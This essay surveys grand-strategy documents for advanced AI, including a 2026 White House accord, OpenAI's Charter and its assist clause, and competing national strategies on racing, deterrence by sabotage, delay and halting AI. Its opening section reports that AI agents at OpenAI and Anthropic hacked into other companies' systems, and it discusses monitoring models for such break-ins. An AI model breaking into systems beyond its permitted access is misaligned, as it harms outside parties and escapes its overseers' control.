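# Grand-strategy documents for governing advanced AI development

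## What a grand-strategy document is and why AI development has them

A grand-strategy document for AI is a short text in which a company, a government or a group of outsiders states what advanced AI is for, which goals to reach first, and what the author will do at a decisive moment. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the best-known example from a company. A recent example with several authors is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026.

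The signatories had to decide who should check whether an AI company's safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for unintended break-ins. A team inside each company is to test whether that monitoring works, an independent outside auditor is to test it again, and a board committee is to receive both sets of reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method, but they agreed to meet regularly and work out standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding".

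If an auditor finds a fault a week before a planned release, the accord requires the board committee to ensure that it is repaired, but the four layers of control don't specify whether the release must wait. They contain no trigger clause, a statement of what the author will do once a given condition is met, and they don't rank safety against speed. A reader has to infer that ranking, which is arguably the strategy itself, from the signing. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, an Axios report on the event, summarized the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

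The accord's title can mislead because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, while American officials now use "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the legal definition remains the same for now, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. Only Congress can change that definition, though the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a proposal. Trump has since claimed that the stock-market regulator will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

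Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable intellectual work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The definition varies slightly from text to text, and this matters a good deal when a promise must be kept once AGI is reached. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

### Plans, principles and patterns

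Grand-strategy documents build on an idea from the study of war and foreign policy. A grand strategy is a long-term plan that ranks an actor's highest goals and fits all its main means to them. The political scientist Barry Posen's shorter definition for states, which the survey *What Is Grand Strategy?* repeats, is "a state's theory about how it can best 'cause' security for itself". Such a theory can be wrong, and people can hold it without writing it down.

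Nina Silove (2018), in *Beyond the buzzword*, traced how scholars have used the term "grand strategy". She found they broadly agree that a grand strategy is long-term, concerns the state's highest priorities, and covers military, diplomatic and economic affairs together, but they disagree on what kind of thing it is. Some mean a grand plan, a detailed and usually written account of ends and the means to reach them. Others mean a grand principle, which describes ends and means in general terms and which leaders may never write down. Still others mean grand behaviour, a lasting pattern in how a state divides its means among its ends, whatever produced the pattern.

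In the early Cold War, the United States had all of these at once. The principle was containment of the Soviet Union. The plan was NSC-68, a paper from President Truman's National Security Council, and the behaviour was the country's defence spending and its part in the Korean War.

A strategy document and a strategy can also exist without each other. American presidents publish a National Security Strategy because Congress requires one, and Alex Roland (2018), in *Article Review 93*, his review of Silove's work, notes that these papers have a reputation for falling short of what Congress asked for. He suspects that successive administrations have been unwilling to rank their listed goals in public. The documents therefore exist without a strategy, or at least without stating one. Peter Trubowitz's work on the presidents after the Cold War, summarised in *What Is Grand Strategy?*, gives an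 example of the reverse. He explains the turn from Bill Clinton's selective engagement abroad to George W. Bush's offensive war by what benefited each man's party at home, which was social spending for the Democrats and defence spending for the Republicans. If he is right, a clear pattern emerged that neither president designed.

It is therefore hard to tell whether AI texts matter, because different causes can lead to the same behaviour, which Roland calls equifinality. A company that publishes a promise to test its models and then tests them may be keeping the promise, or its customers may have left it no choice. Structural realists, who hold that the distribution of power among states largely determines what states do, go further and argue that written strategies have no influence of their own and merely reflect the underlying pressures. *What Is Grand Strategy?* replies that such theories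 explain very little, since a state that faces a rising rival may attack it early, cooperate with it or retrench, and the balance of power alone does not determine which. It seems that someone defending AI companies' texts could give the same reply, although how much choice competition leaves a company has to be established case by case.

The survey also includes the objection that Silove's categories of plan, principle and behaviour differ mainly in the evidence a scholar needs to show that a strategy exists, so they do little to sort out the field's debates. This is a fair criticism of the categories as a way to organise the literature, but for the study of AI texts it is closer to a reason to use them. Anyone can establish the plan by reading the document, while establishing the behaviour requires information on budgets, staffing and release dates.

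Silove wrote about states, and Roland notes that she does not ask whether anyone else can have a grand strategy. A frontier developer has no army or embassies, but it has computing power, staff, money, research that it can publish or withhold, and some influence on lawmakers, and it has to fit these to a goal that may be years away. That seems enough for the term to apply, though a company's document can organize only the company's own work, not the industry's. Paul D. Miller (2016) drew a similar limit for governments in *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane*, where he wrote that a master concept can tie together the planning of a whole government but not of a whole nation.

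### Who writes them, and for whom

A strategic text, then, is a short written statement of grand strategy. Four kinds matter for AI, and they differ in author and audience.

An AI developer's founders or leaders write its charter. Staff, recruits, investors, rivals and officials all read it, and they want different things from it. A government writes a national strategy first for its own ministries, and then for the firms and foreign governments that have to guess what it will fund or forbid.

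Joint declarations have several signatories, such as the governments at a summit or, in the accord's case, a president and six companies. The list of signatories is part of the content. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's chief executive Lisa Su attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

Researchers and campaigners also write proposals for people who hold power they lack themselves. *What Is Grand Strategy?* calls this kind of writing a "blueprint", a broad vision meant to influence what a government does later. An outsider can rank goals more freely than a minister who must live with the ranking, but nobody has to act on the outsider's proposal.

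None of these is a law, which a legislature can back with penalties and a court can apply. A treaty differs from a summit declaration in a similar way, because it binds states to one another under international law. The line between voluntary commitments and law is not sharp, though. Arnold & Porter's lawyers warn that commitments like the accord's can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The signatories also left open that lawmakers might adopt their measures.

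Technical safety policies are harder to distinguish from strategic texts because the same company often writes both. A developer uses a safety policy to specify tests, danger levels and safeguards for particular models, and a strategic text to explain why it builds such models at all and what it would give up to build them safely. The accord combines the two. Its four layers read like the outline of a safety policy, but its title and the ceremony around it fit a declaration of purpose.

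### How the idea reached AI

In a 2017 talk at the EA Global conference in Boston, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy." His argument rested on a conjecture he found plausible, that making an AI system do what its builder wants may not be very hard if the builder can test the finished system at length, as a drug company tests a drug, but may be almost impossible otherwise. If so, safety depends on whether developers have the time and the incentive to test. That depends in turn on whether they are racing one another, which computer scientists cannot settle in the laboratory.

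Dafoe cited a survey of AI researchers that he had helped run as evidence that the matter was pressing. Respondents as a group gave a 10–20% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive within the next 10 or 20 years. The survey team defined this as machines better than all humans at every task, which is much stricter than most definitions of AGI. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, up to human extinction. Dafoe nonetheless thought it politically infeasible to stop AI progress, so he focused on how to steer it.

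When an audience member asked what a governing board for AI might look like, Dafoe declined to prescribe one. He said any regime for developing AI should have a constitution, meaning an explicit text about its purpose, framed around the common good. The regime should be transparent enough for citizens, if possible the citizens of the world, to see that it is building AI according to that text, and it should have a peaceful way to change its leaders if things go badly. Nine years later Trump also used the word "constitution". As a constitution, the accord falls short of Dafoe's criteria because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, not to citizens, and the four layers include no way to change who is in charge.

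*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, has a chapter on a grand strategy for humanity. The book is about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and AI is a large part of why Ord thinks such a strategy is necessary. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about one in ten. He multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. His total for all existential risks was about one in six.

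Ord's strategy has three phases. Humanity first reaches what he calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In the second phase, the long reflection, people take as much time as they need to work out which future would be best. They pursue humanity's potential only after that.

The words "stays low" carry more than they seem to, as a calculation of Ord's shows, which the forum post *What is existential security* reproduces. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, the chance of surviving all centuries to come is

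(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905,

because the shrinking risks add up to only about 10% however long the series runs. The post's author adds that a constant risk would also do if it were tiny enough: one in 100 trillion per year, over a trillion years, comes to about 1%.

The order of the phases makes this a strategy. Ord puts off the question of which future is best until the danger has passed, so people who disagree about the final goal can still agree on the first step. They do need some reason to care about the outcome. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised the book's "ambitious" strategy but found Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete. Ord also appeals to concern for people alive now and to what past generations handed down, so a reader who doubts the argument about the future need not reject the plan.

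### What an author might want from a text

An author can use a strategic text to set priorities, to signal and to commit. Setting priorities leads people in the organisation to make consistent choices in situations their leaders didn't foresee. Signalling lets outsiders learn what the author intends, or believe that they have. A commitment makes it difficult or impossible for the author to break a promise later. A safety team at one of the accord's signatories might cite the accord when it asks for a bigger budget, and a regulator might read the signatures as a sign that the companies expect audits to become normal. It is much less clear that the accord would hold anybody to an audit that threatened a profitable release, since Trump claimed only that it was "morally binding".

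All of these uses face the same difficulty, a divergence of interests between a text's author and its readers or co-signatories. Ord's plan largely leaves this out, because he treats humanity as if it were one agent. He acknowledged this in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview named after his book. In a single-player game, he said, the problem would not be that hard, since the player could develop its power more carefully. But in the actual world, if one country holds off, others might run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk.

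Parties can also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if some people put the danger at 50% and others at 2%, the ones with the low estimates will be the ones who go ahead. Dafoe described a related limit in 2017, when he said the conjecture about testing applied only to a single builder who knows what they want, not to whether everybody could agree on what to build. Five of the accord's six companies compete to offer frontier models, and each gains something if the other four take their audits more seriously than it does. The sixth, Nvidia, sells chips and earns more when the others build faster.

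## What these texts contain and which strategies are on offer

The ranking and the trigger clause that the White House accord lacks are two of five elements that a strategic text can contain, though few authors supply them all:

- the end, which is the state of affairs the author wants to bring about;
- the theory of how AI development will go, meaning what causes what, and roughly when;
- the ranking of goals, which settles what gives way when two of them conflict;
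- the trigger clauses, which tie an action to a stated condition;
- the rule for changing the text, meaning who may amend it and how.

Much of the rest depends on the theory. Two authors may both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they will write different triggers if one expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly and the other expects it to develop over decades. The rule for change is easy to overlook, but it matters because an author who can rewrite the other four elements overnight has committed to little.

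### OpenAI's Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. The Charter is about 430 words long and contains a mission statement and four principles. OpenAI introduced it as a strategy it had refined over two years.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so judging whether AGI exists depends on which work counts and how it is weighed. For example, it is unclear whether a system that outperformed every office worker but couldn't do plumbing would qualify. OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. Being first is therefore a means to the mission, which OpenAI could in principle fulfil even if someone else built AGI first.

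Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gets over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" leaves a lot of room, since any company that built AGI would concentrate some power. OpenAI comes closest to a ranking when it writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in somebody else's interest. This one puts humanity above investors and staff, though humanity can't take OpenAI to court for breaching it. In the next sentence OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimize, rather than eliminate, conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. So it foresaw that its interests would diverge from those of the people who would pay for AGI.

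The principle on long-term safety contains a promise to do safety research and to spread its results, followed by the assist clause.

The "Technical leadership" principle contains most of the Charter's causal theory. OpenAI maintains that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AGI changes society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This claim could be wrong, and it is in tension with the principle before it. If every careful laboratory concludes that it has to be at the front, they will create the race that OpenAI feared. Outside the assist clause, OpenAI did not rank the two principles, so a manager choosing between two more months of testing and keeping the lead would find support for either choice.

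Finally, under "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promises to work with other institutions and to provide public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. It warns in the same sentence that safety and security concerns will probably reduce this publishing later, so OpenAI could publish less without breaking its promise. This warning is the closest thing in the Charter to a rule for change, but it covers only one promise, and there is no amendment clause for the rest. OpenAI wrote that the Charter would guide it throughout AGI's development, which suggests permanence, but nothing in the text would stop OpenAI's leaders from replacing it.

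### The assist clause

The assist clause commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The stated reason is that a race late in development could leave no time for adequate precautions. If OpenAI dropped out and helped the leader, the leader could slow down without losing its lead. This works best with two contenders. If there were five, three would still be competing with the leader, and the clause would help only if OpenAI's support gave the leader a comfortable margin.

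OpenAI did not say who decides whether a project is value-aligned, so by default the decision falls to OpenAI, which competes with the project. It also did not say whose values it meant. A laboratory inside a large listed company might pass if "value-aligned" means sincerely interested in safety, but fail if it means putting a duty to humanity ahead of shareholders. "Safety-conscious" is an easier standard to meet, since a project can care about safety and still be unsafe.

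"Close" has the same problem, although OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Small differences of opinion can decide whether that condition is met. If a forecaster gives the rival a 25% chance of reaching AGI in any one year, its chance of succeeding within two years is 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%, and OpenAI may carry on. At 30% a year, the chance is 1 − 0.70² = 51%, and OpenAI has to stop. Few people could defend one of these annual figures against the other. The rival must also be close "before we do", so the clause arguably has no effect while OpenAI believes it is ahead, as a company that can see its own unreleased models but not its competitors' often will.

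The promised assistance could mean lending engineers, providing computing power, sharing research, or only leaving the market. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which would require the consent of the leading project, and that project may not want a rival's staff near its secrets. It is also unclear what happens if two projects qualify, because OpenAI promised to stop competing with "this project", which, read literally, lets it keep competing with all the others.

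The vagueness has some justification, since nobody in 2018 could know which projects would be close or what kind of help would be useful, and an exact trigger might have been set off by a false alarm. But OpenAI could have kept that flexibility and still named an outside panel to judge the two conditions. Under the clause as written, OpenAI accepts second place in principle but decides for itself whether the conditions have been met.

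### Winning the race, or threatening whoever tries

Researchers have proposed strategies to governments with the same five elements, and the simplest strategy is to develop advanced AI first. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposes this in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo to the US president from 2025. The memo's goal is American dominance "for the next century". Its theory is that AI will reward the country that leads it, as it says mechanization, electrification and digitization did. It judges the contest with China to be close. American private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023, but China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, roughly 8,950 terawatt-hours against 4,439.

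SCSP wants several parallel crash programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, including a government computing cluster on a military base under a general's command. It also wants the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others have turned into weapons against the United States. Its defensive measures mostly concern theft, sabotage and export controls. Apart from a line about norms to reduce "global risks", SCSP proposes nothing to deal with a system that its own builders can't control.

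*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), challenges the theory on its own terms, arguing that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. It says a country needs a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI leads to profit or success in war, and describes six. SCSP's analogy doesn't include any theory of victory. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* makes a related criticism of the idea of a sprint to a finish line, and predicts a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies.

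A supporter of racing can answer that AGI may be different. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two views. One is that rivals imitate and invest, so an early lead shrinks, as it did with earlier technologies. The other is that the leader could entrench its position permanently. If the second view is right, even a short lead is very valuable, but the same argument gives China an equally strong reason to stop the United States from gaining that lead.

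*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds its strategy on that reason. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Schmidt is the same person discussed earlier, although this text gives nearly the opposite advice about a national bid for dominance. The strategy has three parts: nonproliferation, to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists; competitiveness, to keep a state from falling behind economically and militarily; and deterrence, through "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM).

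Suppose one state races to build superintelligence. Its rivals are in danger if it loses control of the system, and it can dominate them if it keeps control. Either way, they have a reason to interfere, for example by secretly sabotaging a training run or physically destroying a data centre. The first state can foresee this, so it doesn't race. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to nuclear deterrence.

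The political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts nearly every step of the argument for MAIM. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could also prevent the attack. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first all the time.

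*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out a further difficulty. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for a rival government to look in and do damage. Companies that improve their security would move out of this narrow range.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures that partly address the fear of escalation. Rivals would spell out in advance the steps from espionage to physical strikes, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI work. These measures would make a misunderstanding less likely and less deadly, but they don't settle how much progress is too much, which seems to me the harder part of Mazarr's objection. A threat with an unknown threshold can fail to deter and still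 start a war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although shared catastrophic risks could create room for cooperation. The model supports the claim that rivals will interfere with each other, but gives less support to the hope that the threat alone will be enough.

### Surviving the transition

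Mazarr proposes an alternative because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers anyone total control. The United States and China could then promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, monitor those programmes closely, keep up technically, and above all make their own societies and data centres hard to cripple. He admits that beliefs matter as much as facts, since either side would again be tempted to strike if it came to expect one decisive threshold.

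RAND, which published Mazarr's essay, has also published a fuller strategy along these lines. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States avoids a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

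Mueller and Frelinger explained on RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) that the name comes from nuclear history. In the 1950s, each superpower feared a surprise attack that would disarm it. By the late 1960s, their arsenals could survive a first strike, so leaders could ride out a crisis without responding at once. Mueller compared AGI development to shooting rapids, where surviving the race is a large part of the task. Like a crew carried along by the current, governments have only a limited ability to change the technology's speed or direction. Frelinger added that nobody has mapped the course ahead.

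Advocates of racing object that a country that focuses on resilience is giving up the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, replies that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive strategy. This answer is fair for a long contest but weak if the first country to reach the goal can stop the others from catching up.

People who worry about losing control of AI have a different complaint, which I find more serious. Hardened data centres and a calmer relationship with China don't help much if the danger is the AI itself. Mueller grants that he and Frelinger were looking mainly at geopolitics and that AI development raises other concerns. Their strategy assumes that governments can't do much about the pace of AI development, which protects it from this complaint. Two other proposals can work only if that assumption is false.

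### Delaying superintelligence, or closing the gate

In *AI 2040* (2026), Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues describe a future in which humanity postpones superintelligence until 2040. They present their proposal, Plan A, as a story with dates. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The parties also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's AI chips. In Plan A this threat backs up an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as a substitute for trust.

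Larsen and his co-authors expect the present race to end in extinction or in a tiny group's control of the world. They reject the race-to-win argument that a responsible leader can pause when things get dangerous, because they don't think the winner would have much of a lead or would use it to slow down.

The obvious objection to mutual restraint is that one side will cheat. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to study when two states can sustain restraint without directly observing each other. A state is partly deterred if it expects to suffer from the catastrophe its cheating might cause. But if it cheats to reach AGI first, only the prospect of detection will deter it, and that prospect deters less as AGI gets closer because little time remains to punish cheating.

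A toy version, much simpler than RAND's model, makes the last point clearer. Let *g* be the gain from a secret head start, *q* the chance that the rival detects it, *c* the yearly value of the cooperation the rival would then withdraw, and *n* the number of years until AGI. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

g < q × c × n.

With g = 5, q = 0.5 and c = 2, the right-hand side is 10 when AGI is ten years away, and the deal holds. When AGI is four years away, the right-hand side is 4, and the deal breaks down.

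Plan A's deal comes very late on this reckoning. Larsen and his co-authors have some answers. Public research would raise the chance of detection, and the threat to chips is a punishment that doesn't need many years to take effect. The delay also increases *n*. This last answer is circular but still has some use. A state that expects the deal to hold sees eleven years of cooperation ahead and has reason to comply, while one that expects it to collapse sees about one year and has reason to cheat. Compliance therefore depends a lot on what each side thinks the other expects.

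Plan A also doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. It recommends adoption and predicts only the later effects. It asks critics to put rival plans through the same exercise by writing a detailed and plausible story in which the plan succeeds. This is a reasonable demand. SCSP's memo, for instance, has no such story about what China does while the general builds his cluster.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments close the "gates" to AGI, with no date for reopening them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let developers build powerful "Tool AI" that lacks the full combination. Governments would track computing power and cap how much anyone may use to train or run a model. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would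 face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they weren't careless. Safer systems would be exempt from strict liability, and regulation would tighten as the danger grew.

Aguirre's theory contradicts SCSP's. He thinks AGI will absorb power rather than grant it, so winning the race wouldn't give a nation the power it seeks. If leaders came to believe this, they'd have a selfish reason to stop. The plan is weakest in the period before they believe it. He answers that only a handful of companies make specialized AI chips, so enforcement can work through the supply chain, and that countries can begin with oversight and liability at home.

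That answer works only while advanced AI needs a great many advanced chips, and Barnett and Scher warn, in their discussion of sabotage, that this could change. Aguirre would have liability as a second line of defence, since it depends on what a system can do rather than on the chips behind it, but only where courts can reach the developer. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual global halt, but concede that it would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. Aguirre thinks Tool AI would supply much of the benefit. Barnett and Scher want governments to start with an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery for a halt, which they think should be uncontroversial even among people who never want to use it.

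### Keeping the choice open

RAND's Freedom of Action strategy also rests on the case for building such machinery before deciding whether to use it. According to *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Clark, 2026), RAND thinks too much about the path to superintelligence is unknown for the United States to settle on one course, so the country should spend money now to keep several open. RAND would invest in AI safety and in ways for people to keep control of their lives, and build the means to monitor AI projects at home and abroad and to verify agreements. It would also overhaul the national security agencies and prepare citizens, firms and officials for crises, including through "break-glass" plans.

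RAND sorts the strategies into three families. Coexistence includes American dominance, joint development with China, and looser preparedness through voluntary commitments and phased deployment. Denial includes a verified moratorium, the destruction of foreign programmes, and hardened settlements where some people could survive if all else failed. Acceleration, which Clark thinks mostly describes current American policy, leaves safety to markets and rapid trial and error.

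A government that waits in order to keep its options open loses some of them. None of the four sets of measures, as Clark lists them, slows development, and a moratorium gets harder as chips and know-how spread. If the danger is close, a government that waits for more information is in effect choosing acceleration.

One can reply that the other strategies would have to begin with many of the same purchases. A government that adopted Plan A, for example, would need verification technology before it could sign anything. RAND's study of restraint supports this, finding that a state can't prove it is complying if it can't see into its own AI industry. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) similarly ends its comparison of six strategies with "no-regret" steps. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues,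 2026) reduces the common ground to two prerequisites: an ecosystem in which people coexist with AI and retain meaningful agency, and a security architecture that keeps competing actors stable enough to build it. I think the reply works for the first few years of spending, but it leaves open when a president should stop preparing and choose a strategy.

| Strategy | End | Theory | Ranking | Trigger | What would change it |
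|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to win (SCSP) | US dominance | AGI rewards the country that leads it | Lead over China first | AGI weaponized against the US: options to destroy, disrupt or delay it | No rule |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No catastrophe from rival states, terrorists or uncontrolled AI | Rivals will sabotage a dash for superintelligence | Balance of power above a monopoly for anyone | A rival's bid for sole superintelligence: sabotage | Loss of the ability to see or disable rival projects |
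| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | No strategic disaster on the way to AGI | Progress is uneven and governments barely control its pace | Avoiding disaster above winning | None central; it applies whatever course AI takes | Adjustment as dangers appear |
| Plan A (*AI 2040*) | A flourishing future without an AI catastrophe | Racing ends in extinction or concentrated power | Safety and openness above speed | A breakdown of the deal: threat to chips | Superintelligence follows in 2040 |
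| Closed gates (Aguirre) | A future in human hands | AGI takes power from whoever builds it | Human control above AGI's benefits | High autonomy, generality and intelligence combined: strict liability | A decision by humanity as a whole, once science and governance are ready |
| Freedom of Action (RAND, as Clark describes it) | US advantage and human survival with agency | Too uncertain to commit to one path | Open options above early commitment | Break-glass plans for crises | A choice among strategies as uncertainties resolve |

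### Disputes about facts and disputes about ends

RAND lists five factual uncertainties that separate the strategies: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether rivals can agree on restraint, whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress another's AI programme. SCSP's strategy works only if a decisive advantage is possible and the danger is fairly distant. The strategy from Hendrycks and colleagues depends on suppression working, and Plan A depends on restraint working. Aguirre's case depends on coexistence with AGI not being feasible yet.

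Evidence could in principle settle these disputes, but for some of them it would arrive too late. Nobody can observe whether an AGI lead is permanent until somebody has one, so governments will have to act on their beliefs in the meantime. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants faced an imagined AGI crisis. Their beliefs about first-mover advantage shaped which responses they considered. In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each side similarly weighs the benefit of moving first against the risk it perceives. Two governments with the same values could choose opposite strategies because they estimate the odds differently.

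Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) describes one of them using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everyone, as the badness of suffering gives everybody a reason to reduce it. Agent-relative reasons come from a particular role or relationship, such as an American president's duty to Americans. Suppose a Chinese project were two years from AGI and everyone agreed that it was safe and would share the benefits fairly. An American developer that had made OpenAI's 2018 promise would have to help it. SCSP would count the same event as a defeat, even if the project passed every safety test.

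It isn't always obvious whether a disagreement is about facts or values. SCSP writes of "free versus authoritarian nations", but somebody who cares equally about everyone could still want America to win if they thought an authoritarian victory would be worse for the whole world, and their disagreement with the Charter would then be about facts. Aguirre and Plan A both favor slowing down and can look like allies on every practical question, but they don't want quite the same future. Plan A leads to superintelligence in 2040. Aguirre objects that such an AI might treat people well and the future would still belong to it. He allows that humanity may one day choose to build it anyway, but he gives no procedure for eight billion people to decide.

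RAND's Freedom of Action strategy aims both to secure "U.S. geopolitical advantage" and to ensure "humanity's survival with agency", but its statement of purpose doesn't rank these goals. No ranking is needed as long as the same spending serves both. If a moratorium made humanity safer but ended the U.S. lead, a president would have to choose between them.

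## How a short text steers decisions inside an organisation

Most decisions in a ministry or an AI company are made by people far below the top. A security engineer decides who may copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A recruiter decides whether to look for safety researchers or salespeople. Each knows their own job but has only a rough idea of what the others are doing, so their decisions can conflict even when each one is sensible.

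The economist Eric Van den Steen developed a mathematical theory of this problem. His paper *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2017) defines a strategy as the "smallest set of choices to optimally guide (or force) other choices". An earlier draft, *A Theory of Explicitly Formulated Strategy* (2012), required the set to be "sufficient to guide all other choices and decisions". The later definition lets a leader leave some choices unguided when guiding them would not be worthwhile.

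### Why a few choices can be enough

*A Formal Theory of Strategy* (Van den Steen, 2013, working-paper version) models a group of people who each make one choice on a common project. A choice adds value if it is right on its own, and adds more for each other choice it fits. Everyone learns what is right for their own task and how it connects to neighbouring tasks, but not what the others will choose. Without guidance, each person picks the option that looks best in isolation. The paper then adds a strategist, who can investigate some of the questions at a cost and announce a few choices before anyone else acts.

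A simplified version of his result shows what one announced choice is worth. Suppose *n* people adapt to it. Each gains *v* from fitting in with it and gives up *s* by passing over the option that looked best in isolation. There is a chance *d* that the organisation abandons the announced choice before it takes effect, and working out the right choice costs *c*. The net gain is

n × [v × (1 − d) − s] − c.

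With v = 5, s = 1 and d = 0.1, each person who adapts adds 3.5, so forty people add 140 before effort is subtracted. In this model a person can adapt to only one announced choice, so a second announcement helps mainly by reaching people the first one missed. If it reaches three of them, it adds 10.5, so the strategist should leave it out when working it out takes effort valued at 15.

A strategy can be short. In Van den Steen's example, where all choices depend equally on one another and investigating is free, announcing four or five choices out of 100, or six or seven out of 1,000, is usually enough to get the best possible result. If everyone cares about the whole project and not just their own task, announcing one choice is enough. This suggests that it is harder to steer decisions with a text when members' goals differ from the leader's.

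The example favours a short text because every choice affects every other. Departments in real companies have fewer links between them, and Van den Steen expects an effective strategy to contain one or two choices for each function, such as marketing or production. A longer text is therefore better when the work splits into fairly separate parts. It is also better when investigation is easy, or when conditions are stable enough for more of the announced choices to last. He expects start-ups and long-range planners to need shorter strategies because few of their choices will survive.

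The formula also helps to decide which sentences belong in a text. A useful choice affects many others (a large *n*), is likely to last (a small *d*), and must be one that people couldn't have guessed. Van den Steen says that "maximize shareholder value" is a poor strategic choice because it is easy to guess, while a decision to stay out of an attractive market can be a very good one.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter that AGI will benefit all of humanity gives researchers little guidance, because they could claim that almost any project does so. The statement that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge is more useful to a manager, since it bears on hiring, fundraising and how much computing power to buy. The assist clause, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a qualifying rival and start helping it, is the most surprising, as few employees expect this of their company. But it affects hardly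 any daily decisions while nobody thinks a rival qualifies.

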